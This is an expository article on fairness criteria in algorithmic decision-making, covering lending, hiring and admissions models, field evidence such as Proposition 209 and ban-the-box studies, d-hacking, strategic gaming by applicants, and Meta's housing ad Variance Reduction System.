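Whether scores underestimate a particular group is an empirical question. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their later repayment would justify, apparently because their short credit histories resembled those of young people. A constraint that protected recent immigrants would therefore be more likely to help them than the basic model suggests. The error went the other way for black borrowers, who fell behind on their accounts more often than other people with similar scores, even after the staff adjusted for estimated income and location. If a bank overestimates a group's chance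 of repaying, it already lends to that group too freely, and a constraint that increases lending is more likely to do harm.

The second finding does not settle whether black borrowers were inherently riskier at a given score, because the staff had no information about their wealth or employment. The report also found that black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest rates on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores, and higher rates make loans harder to repay. The model, however, depends on how often people default on the loans they are actually offered.

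### If refusal does harm too

In the model, refusal is harmless because people who do not get a loan keep their score. Liu and colleagues note that in reality an unsuccessful application can lower a person's score, but they consider this effect small compared with that of a default. Refusal could matter more in other ways, since someone who cannot borrow may have to close a business or turn to a more expensive lender.

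They show how to include this cost. If Δp(x) is the expected effect of getting a loan and Δn(x) the expected effect of refusal, the group's average changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) [τ(x) Δp(x) + (1 − τ(x)) Δn(x)]

Each loan is now worth Δp(x) − Δn(x), because it also spares the applicant the harm of being refused. Their results still hold if this difference rises with the score and the unconstrained policy still does not lower the group's average. The second condition is easy to violate. The next table shows group A's average change in the five-level example if every rejected applicant loses 0, 20 or 50 points.

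| Share of A that gets a loan | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 20 points | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (unconstrained) | +14.6 | +0.6 | −20.4 |
| 50% | +16.1 | +6.1 | −8.9 |
| 75% | +6.75 | +1.75 | −5.75 |
| 90% (parity, with A at 5%) | −5.6 | −7.6 | −10.6 |

With a refusal penalty of 20 points, the theorem barely holds. Above about 21 points, the unconstrained bank causes active harm. Above about 34 points, full demographic parity leaves group A better off than no constraint, even in the case that was most damaging when refusal carried no penalty. At 50 points, the figure Valdrighi and colleagues used, every policy lowers the average score, and the unconstrained one lowers it most. The case against demographic parity therefore depends on a small penalty for refusal as well as a large one for default.

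Studies of actual borrowers suggest that people near a lender's cutoff can end up worse off if they are refused than if they are approved. *Credit and Income Inequality* (Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, 2020) examines small-business owners who applied to a bank that approved loans using a credit-score cutoff. Five years later, successful applicants' incomes were more than 10% higher than they would have been after a refusal, mostly because poor applicants moved up. The study estimates the difference between getting a loan and being refused, but doesn't separate the benefit of the loan from the harm of refusal. That difference is enough to establish which of two policies is better for a group, but establishing active harm requires knowing what happens to people who are refused.

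*Expanding Credit Access* describes an experiment in South Africa in which a lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants whom it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The loans carried an annual interest rate of 200%, yet borrowers saw significant net benefits across a wide range of outcomes. This also supports the assumption that lenders are more cautious than borrowers' interests require, at least near the cutoff. Modest pressure to lend more would probably have helped these applicants.

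Active harm in the model comes from lending to people well below the cutoff, and there is less evidence about this group. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) evaluated a digital loan in Nigeria that some applicants received at random, whatever their credit score. After an average of three months, approval had substantially increased subjective well-being but had no significant effect on other measures of welfare, and the researchers could rule out large effects on income in either direction. These results give no sign that lending to low scorers hurts them quickly. But three months is too short to observe the harm that Liu and colleagues describe, in which a default lowers someone's score and makes it harder to borrow again.

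## Long-run effects in later models and in field studies

Liu and colleagues follow applicants through a single round of loans, and nobody in their model behaves differently because of the rule. If a criterion stays in force for years, workers may train more or less because of it, employers may revise their opinions, and each round of decisions changes who applies in the next. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, survey work on long-term fairness, meaning fairness judged over a period in which decisions change the population they act on. They warn that off-the-shelf fairness methods may not achieve it. Some models in this literature predict lasting harm and others lasting benefit, often from the same criterion, and most of the disagreement is about how people respond.

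### Incentives to train

The best-known model of this kind, from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), is older than the field of fair machine learning. Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action could be temporary. Under the policy they modeled, employers must give the better of two jobs to workers from each group at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

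Before applying, each worker decides whether to pay for training. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups. Employers cannot see who has trained. They see a noisy test result and the worker's group, and they promote anyone who scores above a standard s, which they set lower for a group if they believe more of its members have trained. If the better job is worth ω to a worker, training is worth

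β(s) = ω × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

where F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below the standard. Everyone whose cost is below β(s) trains. Beliefs are self-confirming when the standard that follows from them leads exactly the expected share of workers to train, and this can happen at several different shares. Employers may therefore expect little of group A, hold it to a harsh standard and so discourage training, which proves them right even though the groups began identical.

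As a numerical example, suppose training costs range evenly from $0 to $10,000 and the better job is worth $10,000. Trained workers pass the test half the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains 1 unit by promoting a trained worker and loses 4 by promoting an untrained one.

If employers expect 80% of group B to have trained, they will promote members of that group with unclear results. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, which is worth $8,000, so 80% do train. If employers expect 50% of group A to have trained, they will promote only those who pass. Training is then worth $5,000, and 50% train.

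Now suppose the law requires equal promotion rates and group A is 10% of the workforce. It costs employers less to promote people in group A who failed the test than to turn away good candidates in group B. At first they promote 60% of those who failed. An untrained worker in group A now has a 68% chance of promotion, so training is worth only $3,200, and only 32% of the next cohort train. To keep the rates equal, employers then have to promote even more people who failed, and the share who train falls to 24%, then 21%, and settles at 20%.

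| | Share trained | Value of training | Share promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, with or without the rule | 80% | $8,000 | 84% |
| Group A, without the rule | 50% | $5,000 | 25% |
| Group A, once the rule has taken full effect | 20% | $2,000 | 84% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The criterion is met exactly, but the gap in training has doubled from 30 points to 60. Employers now have an even lower opinion of group A, and they are again correct. If the government repealed the rule, they would go back to the harsh standard.

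Whether this counts as harm depends on the measure. After subtracting training costs, a chance at the better job was worth an average of $1,250 to members of group A before the rule, and is worth $8,200 under it. The rule damages the group's skills and reputation, but the group's income suffers only if the rule ends. The model leaves out any harm that a bad reputation does outside work.

The same rule can also work as its supporters hope. Lowering a standard encourages training if hardly anyone could meet it before, because training then improves a worker's chance of meeting it, but discourages training if the standard was already easy. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that the rule will eliminate the stereotype if the test is a poor indicator of who has trained, or if training would be a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest possible incentive. The example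 does not meet the second condition, since training costs $5,000 on average and can be worth $8,000.

They also show that a modest preference can widen a skill gap that comes from real differences in training costs, with no stereotype involved. They think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the theory in a laboratory. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but participants' behaviour diverged from the predicted patronizing outcome. This is some reason to doubt that the patronizing outcome is as likely as the good one, though a laboratory experiment cannot reproduce years of schooling or the beliefs that employers bring to work.

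### A temporary rule

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful result with the same criterion, demographic parity. In their model, workers start in a temporary job market and later move into a permanent one. Demographic parity applies only to entry into the temporary market. In the permanent market, employers hire anyone with a good enough record, regardless of group.

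In Hu and Chen's model, a group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs. A better reputation makes education cheaper for the next generation by improving the group's access to resources. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so parity at entry brings in equally able people from each, although those from group A have less education at first. As some of them do well, group A's reputation rises and later cohorts arrive better prepared. Hu and Chen prove that the two groups' reputations converge. Employers then choose to hire at equal rates, so the rule no longer constrains them.

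If employers want more skilled workers than they can find, this outcome is better for group A than hiring without regard to group, and no worse for group B. The members of group B who lose a place at entry would not have held a skilled job in the permanent market anyway. But if demand for skilled work is limited, the additional workers push down wages, and the argument no longer works.

Under Coate and Loury's rule, an unskilled worker gets the better job and keeps it, whereas in Hu and Chen's model the worker gets a first chance and then has to perform, so workers still have a reason to become skilled. Hu and Chen's hopeful result also depends on a link between reputation and the cost of education. If group A's costs were higher because its schools were bad and stayed bad whatever its members achieved, parity at entry would not close the gap.

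### Lending over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to 100 rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* and also simulated college admissions and the allocation of attention. Srinivasan (2020), summarizing the lending results in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports that a bank required to satisfy equal opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a bank maximizing only profit. The gap in credit scores between the groups widened as a result, but the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that the constraint could count as better or worse for the group, depending on whether one measures its welfare by credit scores or by access to loans.

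The simulations also showed a problem with applying the criterion one year at a time. Suppose a bank approves 40% of good borrowers in both groups in a bad year and 80% in both groups in a good year. Group A has 300 good borrowers in the bad year and 100 in the good year, while group B has 100 in the bad year and 300 in the good year. Over the two years, the bank approves 50% of good borrowers in group A and 70% in group B, even though it satisfied equal opportunity each year. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each subset disappears or reverses in the total.

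Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, work out where such processes end up. A person is either qualified or not, which the bank cannot observe directly. After each decision, qualified people may stay qualified and unqualified people may become so, with probabilities that depend on whether the bank approved them. If α is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

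α′ = g₀ × (1 − α) + g₁ × α

Here g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person remains so, each averaged over approvals and refusals. Approval can raise these chances by giving people resources or encouragement, or lower them by making people feel they no longer need to try. Zhang and colleagues call these the "leg-up" and "lack of motivation" effects.

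Suppose a fairness constraint raises group A's approval rate from 50% to 80% for qualified applicants and from 10% to 20% for unqualified ones. The table gives two invented sets of responses and, for each, the share of group A that would be qualified in the long run if approval rates stayed at those levels.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who stay qualified: after approval, after refusal | 90%, 70% | 70%, 90% |
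| Unqualified people who become qualified: after approval, after refusal | 40%, 20% | 20%, 40% |
| Long-run qualified share before the constraint | 52% | 66% |
| Long-run qualified share under the constraint | 63% | 58% |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for groups that respond differently to decisions but whose scores are equally informative. If each process has a single equilibrium, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification when the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it when lack of motivation dominates. They also prove that when two groups' scores relate differently to qualification and the groups would have become equally qualified without a constraint, imposing either criterion makes them unequally qualified.

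Zhang and colleagues tried their model on the same American credit-score data that Liu and colleagues had used, assuming a "leg-up" effect, in which a loan improves the prospects even of people who were unqualified for it. When both groups responded to loans in the same way, demographic parity generally led to nearly equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity did so less reliably, and sometimes widened the gap when good borrowers who were refused a loan rarely remained good borrowers. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, demographic parity had caused active harm and equal opportunity had not. The two studies measure different things, but their results differ mainly because Liu and colleagues assumed no leg-up effect and made a default cost the borrower 150 points. Neither team observed how an additional loan affected anyone, so the credit data cannot be used to determine which assumption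 is right.

A long-run effect may also be hard to see in real data. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar simulation on COMPAS records, with jail in place of loans and reoffending in place of repayment. When jail made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling in 29% of the 125 sets of responses they tried. A comparison of two dates in such a system could show improvement or decline, depending on the dates.

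### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

The models discussed so far mostly concern effects on the protected group. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the bank must also lose. They start from policies that are efficient on existing data, so any gain in fairness costs the bank something at first. In their credit-score simulation, once loans had changed people's scores, putting more weight on fairness could still leave one side better off and the other no worse off. They also prove when this happens.

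Their main condition concerns applicants from the disadvantaged group at the bank's break-even point. On average, approving such a person must make them less costly to the bank next time than refusing them would. A bank that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises this person's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, while defaulting lowers it so much that the bank will refuse them. If the bank refuses them now, they will still be a break-even applicant next time, and its expected profit is zero. If it approves them now, the first loan also earns nothing on average, but there is an 80% chance of a second loan with an expected profit of 0.25 units, so approval is worth 0.2 units.

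In general, for a bank that counts only the loans it makes, the advantage of approval is

loss on a default × (chance of repaying after one repayment − break-even chance)

This is positive whenever repayment improves a borrower's prospects. A small weight on fairness leads the bank to approve people just below break-even, on whom it loses almost nothing today. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under their Rawlsian measure of fairness, every weight below some critical value is then worse than some larger weight. Their comparison covers only the second round. A bank that also counts its first-round losses would still gain from a small enough increase in the weight, but not necessarily from an increase all the way to the critical value.

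The Rawlsian measure depends only on refusals in the worse-off group, and putting more weight on it never makes the bank stricter with anyone. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the groups, which the bank can also narrow by being stricter with the better-off group. People in that group who are just above break-even then lose the chance to repay and become better customers, so the bank benefits overall only if it gains more on the worse-off group than it loses on the better-off one. The worse-off group must also not overtake the better-off group, or the gap would reopen in the opposite direction. In the simulation, the bank's gain disappeared because the egalitarian measure raised the minimum score for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, from about 600 to as much as 700.

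Lending can benefit the bank while harming applicants. Suppose the bank wants only to minimize mistakes, which include both approving people who default and refusing people who would have repaid. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, either decision is wrong half the time. Suppose the bank approves her, and that repaying would leave her chance of repaying another loan unchanged, while defaulting would cut it to 10%. If she defaults, she becomes easier to classify, because the bank can refuse her next application and be wrong only 10% of the time. Averaged over both outcomes, the bank's expected error rate on her next application falls from 50% to 30%, and so does her chance of repaying. This is how accuracy improved in their extreme simulation while black applicants became less creditworthy.

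Valdrighi and colleagues identify a similar flaw in a measure based on equal opportunity, which counts only refusals of people who would repay. If refusal damages people's prospects more than default does, a bank can improve its score on this measure by refusing more people, because some of those refused become unable to repay and no longer count as wrongly refused.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use a different criterion. They require the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions to stay below a limit. Their price of fairness is the share of the decision-maker's utility that this requirement costs in the worst case:

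price of fairness = maximum over all cases of (1 − best utility with the limit / best utility without it)

In a single round, limiting the gap between the groups can cost the bank nearly 100% of its profit, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose that lending to 99% of each group would be unprofitable, and that the remaining 1% are excellent borrowers in group B and very poor ones in group A. All the bank's profit comes from that 1% of group B, but lending to them widens the gap. If the gap may not exceed its current size, the bank cannot lend to anyone.

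They show that the price can fall almost to zero over many rounds. The bank lends to everyone whose score it expects to rise, even those it will lose money on at first, such as people with a 70% chance of repaying in the five-level example. Their scores gradually rise towards the maximum, where they become profitable, and the early losses matter less and less. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than each of three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit.

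The proof for the ordinary case, in which scores change after every loan, requires that the people the bank invests in hardly ever fail. The failure rate of those people can be at most 1% if scores run from 0 to 100, the better-off group leads by 10 points, and a constant that the theorem requires to be large is set to 10. A bank loses money on someone who repays 99% of the time only if a default costs it more than 99 times its profit on a repaid loan. The theorem therefore covers few of the borrowers whom a bank would otherwise reject as unprofitable. Jabbari and Wang also prove a version with weaker conditions, in which people get many attempts before their score changes, and their policy worked well in a simulation that did not meet one of the stricter conditions. The simulation still assumed that nobody's behaviour changes and that a bank can wait out years of losses. The policy also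 never lends to people whom a loan would be expected to harm, so any part of the gap between the groups that comes from them remains.

### University admissions in California

In 1998, Proposition 209 ended race-based affirmative action at California's public universities. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages. He compared the change in outcomes for applicants from underrepresented minorities with the change for other applicants over the same years. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

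The study found that after the ban, minority applicants moved to lower-quality colleges and became less likely to complete a degree, both overall and in science and engineering. The decline was greatest among the less academically qualified applicants. Minority applicants' average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5%, mostly because of a decline among Hispanic applicants. The "mismatch hypothesis" predicts the opposite. It holds that preferences place students at universities that are too demanding for them, so the ban should have helped minority applicants, especially the less academically qualified. Such mismatch would be the equivalent of the harm that Liu and colleagues describe, in which lenders make loans to people who will probably default.

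The University of California Office of the President's *prop209 annotated literature review* quotes an earlier version of the study, in which Bleemer estimated that by the mid-2010s the ban had reduced the number of early-career minority Californians earning over $100,000 by at least 3%. He also found that it had deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying. He suggests that minority applicants gained more in wages from affirmative action than white and Asian applicants at the margin lost.

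*Affirmative action and university fit*, which also uses University of California data, offers some evidence that the ban helped minority students. Their graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and the study attributes 18% of the increase, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. But a university's graduation rate can rise because it admits fewer students who were likely to drop out, even if those students do worse elsewhere. Bleemer follows applicants wherever they went, so his comparison is a better test of whether the ban helped them. Some students may still have gained from a better match, but too few to outweigh the losses.

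The old admissions policy counted race in an applicant's favour but did not require the university to admit equal shares of each group, so it was not a statistical criterion. In the lending model, it most resembles a moderate fairness penalty, which lowers the threshold for group A without closing the gap. Bleemer's results suggest that the university had not gone past the point where further admissions start to hurt, but they do not show where that point is or whether full demographic parity would have passed it.

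### Criminal records on job applications

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers from asking about criminal records on an initial application. One aim is to help black men, who are more likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before such laws took effect and some after. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a typically black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

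Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. But at employers that had to remove the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Black men without a record could no longer show that they had none, and employers probably guessed from race instead.

This rule differs more from a statistical criterion than affirmative action does, because it restricts what the decision-maker may know and does not constrain rates. An equal-callback requirement would have prohibited the gap that the ban produced. The result is therefore evidence against hiding information to achieve fairness, but only weak evidence about demographic parity. It does confirm Coate and Loury's premise that employers use group membership to infer what they cannot observe. Agan and Starr measured callbacks, so their experiment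 does not show how many people found work or what they later earned.

### Conditions and data

Harm to the protected group is not the usual result in these studies. The clearest field evidence on preferences shows a benefit, and the models that predict harm do so only when applicants or institutions respond in particular ways. Each of those responses produces a different pattern in data.

| What matters | A criterion tends to help if | It tends to harm if | Data that would distinguish them |
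|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets selected because of it | Most of them succeed, or failure costs them little | Many fail, and failure is costly | Later outcomes of people just above and below the old cutoff |
| Incentives before the decision | The old standard was discouragingly high | People can now succeed without the skill | Training rates in each group before and after the rule |
| Effects of being selected | It brings resources and experience | It weakens the motivation to improve | Later qualifications of similar people who were accepted and refused |
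| How the institution complies | It selects more people from group A | It refuses more people from group B, or lowers the standard for group A far below what people need to succeed | Selection rates and results for each group separately, as well as the gap |

Ordinary lending records contain little of this evidence. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by approving a random sample of applicants below its cutoff, as the South African lender did. It could then measure long-run effects by following these borrowers and a similar group of refused applicants for several years. To tell whether approval helped people or reduced their motivation, it would have to estimate the effect separately for people who were and were not creditworthy at the start, and for each protected group. The sample would also have to include applicants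 well below the cutoff, because demographic parity can require lending to them.

Even this experiment would miss the effect on training that worried Coate and Loury. People base their decision to train on the standard they expect to face, and a lottery at one bank or employer hardly changes that expectation. Measuring the effect would require whole regions or industries to adopt a criterion at different times, with records of what people studied before they applied.

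## Meeting a fairness measure without serving its purpose

Demographic parity does not require a bank to lend to the most creditworthy applicants in each group, although the lending models assume that the bank will do so. In the example with 400 applicants, the bank lends to 90 people in group B, 81 of whom repay, so it can satisfy parity by lending to any 90 people in group A.

| How the bank picks 90 borrowers from group A | Repaid | Defaulted | Bank's total profit |
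|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 61 | 29 | 66 |
| At random | 36 | 54 | −9 |
| Lowest scores first | 9 | 81 | −90 |

The bottom row is an example of what *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. A lender that wants to exclude a group deliberately picks the group's weakest applicants, and their defaults then seem to justify refusing the group in future. The paper admits that this makes no business sense, and here it would cost the bank 156 units. The middle row is more plausible. A bank that picks applicants carelessly also gives group A a bad record, because 60% of group A's borrowers default, compared with 10% of group B's. As a possible real case, the paper mentions firms that make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. This is an anecdote from a private communication with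 the legal scholar Tal Zarsky.

An employer can also pick the wrong people through ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in one group study engineering and the most talented in another study finance. A firm that recruits from finance courses may hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the first group's best people.

Equal opportunity rules out the bottom row of the table, where the bank approves only 9 of group A's 80 repayers, but it permits random selection. If the bank lent to a random 67.5% of group A, it would approve 67.5% of the group's repayers, the same share as in group B, and 81 of its 135 loans to group A would end in default. Equalized odds would prevent this unless the bank also approved 67.5% of the applicants in group B who would default.

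Equal opportunity has another weakness when a decision changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) describes a classifier that satisfies the criterion by influencing who counts as qualified, in a case where a judge decides which prisoners to release. Suppose that 80 of 100 prisoners in a group would not reoffend if released, but that detention would cost 40 of them their jobs and homes and lead them to reoffend later. The judge releases 30 of the 80 and detains everyone else, including those 40. In the records, 40 people did not reoffend and the judge had released 30 of them, so the release rate among qualified prisoners appears to be 75%. But the judge released only 30 of the 80 who would not have reoffended if released, or 37.5%. Defining a qualified prisoner as one who would not reoffend if released fixes this, but nobody can observe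 that for prisoners who stay in detention.

Dwork and colleagues' own remedy is to require similar treatment of similar people. For a yes-or-no decision, any two applicants x and y must satisfy

|P(loan to x) − P(loan to y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) measures how different the two are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank could then not approve low scorers in group A while refusing low scorers in group B. Someone has to supply d, however, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying it among the hardest parts of their proposal. The condition also conflicts with parity when the groups' scores differ a lot. In that case they would keep parity, apply the condition only within each group, and match members of group A with the most similar members of group B, so that the strongest applicants in one group get the same treatment as the strongest in the other.

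### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

A classifier could approve every black man, every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each gender. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce "fairness gerrymandering", in which a rule treats each protected group equally but some combinations of those groups very unequally.

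A bank could produce a milder version without intending to. Suppose it has 100 applicants in each of the four combinations and must equalize its approval rates by race and by gender:

| | Approved without a constraint | Approved with parity by race and by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| White women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| White men | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Black women | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
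| All men, all women | 40%, 30% | 35%, 35% |
| All black applicants, all white applicants | 30%, 40% | 35%, 35% |

When the four groups are the same size, the two parity conditions require only that black women have the same approval rate as white men, and that black men have the same approval rate as white women. They don't limit the difference between black women and black men, which is still 30 points. Even so, the constraint helped black women here by doubling their approval rate.

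*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports 2019 experiments in which Kearns and colleagues applied common fairness algorithms to real data. The algorithms often met their constraints for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

A designer could protect combinations of attributes too, but their number grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations. Protecting every conceivable subgroup is impossible, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect a large but restricted family of subgroups that simple formulas can define. They train the model through a game between two algorithms, a learner that searches for an accurate classifier and an auditor that searches for the subgroup the classifier treats worst. They prove that the auditor's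 task is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods performed it well enough on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. The resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across the family and still made useful predictions.

### Searching for a model that passes

Developers usually train many models and keep one. If they keep the one with the smallest gap between groups on a test, they may be choosing a result that arose by chance, even if they are acting in good faith. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that happens to be statistically significant.

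Suppose a developer trains ten models that each have a true gap in selection rates of 10 points, and tests measure each gap with a bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the ten measured gaps will average about 5.4 points. With 100 such models, the lowest will average about 2.5 points, even though every model's true gap is still 10 points.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training four types of model to reduce the gap in positive predictions between men and women. They randomly split records of Boston mortgage applications into training and test data ten times. Logistic regression did worst on average. The table compares the average results with those from the split on which it did best.

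| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one favourable division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Anyone who looked only at that division would have picked the least fair type as the fairest. The same thing happened with a German credit dataset, where logistic regression's gap averaged 9.2 points but was 0.8 at its best.

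A model's fairness can also change in use, because the people it is applied to may differ from those in the data. Black and colleagues trained the four types on applications from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and tested them on applications from a more rural area nearby. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. They also trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. All eight gaps grew, and in both experiments the model that had looked fairest was not the fairest in the new place. These are small demonstrations with one fairness package, but they cite a larger study of American census data in which moving a model from one state to another changed its fairness unpredictably.

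Searching can still produce a fairer model. If the true gaps of the ten models in the first example had varied as much as the test errors, the winner would have had an average test gap of 3.5 points and an average true gap of 6.7, still better than 10. Black, Kim and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they use one. The two positions are compatible if companies measure the winner again on fresh data. *D-Hacking* also recommends that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

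### When applicants adapt

Applicants respond to a rule too. The study of how they do so, and of how to make decisions that allow for it, goes by the name of strategic classification. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, distinguishes gaming from improvement. A student who switches schools to get a better class rank is gaming an admissions rule, while one who studies harder is improving. In the standard model, an applicant with features x reports whatever features x̂ give the largest value of

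benefit of the decision at x̂ − cost of changing x into x̂

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) show in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that gaming can make a classifier with a fairness constraint less fair than one without it, by the measure the constraint was meant to improve. They call this fairness reversal. In their model, the classifier must use the same threshold for both groups, since the law often forbids separate ones, so a designer can narrow the gap between the groups only by raising or lowering that threshold.

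Suppose applicants' true scores look like this:

| Threshold | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| 70 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 60 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 50 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The most accurate threshold is 70. A designer who cares about parity raises it to 80, which reduces the gap from 25 points to 10. Now suppose everyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points. A threshold of 80 then admits everyone with a true score of at least 60, and the gap is 30 points. The original threshold of 70 would have admitted everyone with a true score of at least 50, for a gap of 20.

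The stricter threshold had reduced the gap by excluding people in group B who scored between 70 and 80, the people who can most easily get back in by gaming. Under the stricter rule, gaming lets in another 45% of group B but only another 25% of group A. Under the original rule, it would have let in another 30% of group B and 35% of group A.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the distribution of scores, there is a range of gaming ability in which reversal occurs if and only if the constrained classifier has the higher threshold. The theorem applies to selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. Reversal was also common in their experiments with several datasets and learning methods, including models that use many features. So a constraint that works by refusing more people is vulnerable to reversal, as well as open to the levelling-down objection.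 The theorem does not cover the separate thresholds in the lending example, and it assumes that the designer chose the rule from data that nobody had yet gamed.

Gaming also affects whether people improve. In Coate and Loury's model, a lower standard for group A could discourage training because untrained workers got promoted anyway. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model applicants who can either game the score or improve. Improving is harder, but it tends to raise the score more and makes the person qualified. Suppose gaming adds 10 points and studying adds 25. Someone with a score of 55 has to study to reach a threshold of 70, but if a fairness constraint lowers group A's threshold to 60, gaming is enough. The lower threshold also lets people with scores between 35 and 45 succeed by studying, when they would otherwise have given up, so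 the overall effect depends on how many people are in each range.

Using simulated applicants based on real credit-score statistics, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that a firm can equalize decisions and still weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if it ignores how applicants respond to its thresholds, whether by gaming them or by improving. This can happen even if both groups find improvement equally easy and differ only in their past qualifications or scores. A firm that anticipates the responses can choose thresholds that satisfy the same criterion and preserve or even strengthen that incentive. But to do this, it must know how difficult gaming and improvement are for applicants and how well each works, and few banks know this.

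### Meta's housing advertisements

The best field evidence on a fairness measure in use comes from online advertising. In 2022 the American government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Under the settlement, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and built a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2025). In January 2023 the department announced that the two sides had agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until June 27, 2026.

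The system compares two shares for each demographic group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements that the target audience saw on Meta over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of one particular advertisement, where an impression is a single showing. The variance is

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

summed over the groups. If men and women have eligible ratios of 50% each and an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. For advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance of at most 10% by gender in 91.7% of cases, and by estimated race in 81%. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction for each showing, and the system adjusts their bids to speed up delivery to one group or slow it down to another.

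Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found three gaps in these terms before running any test. First, the measure counts impressions instead of people. Suppose the audience for a job advertisement is half men and half women. If 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. Second, the targets give every advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while most impressions went uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it has done this. Third, the terms allow levelling down, because they don't prevent the total number of people reached from falling.

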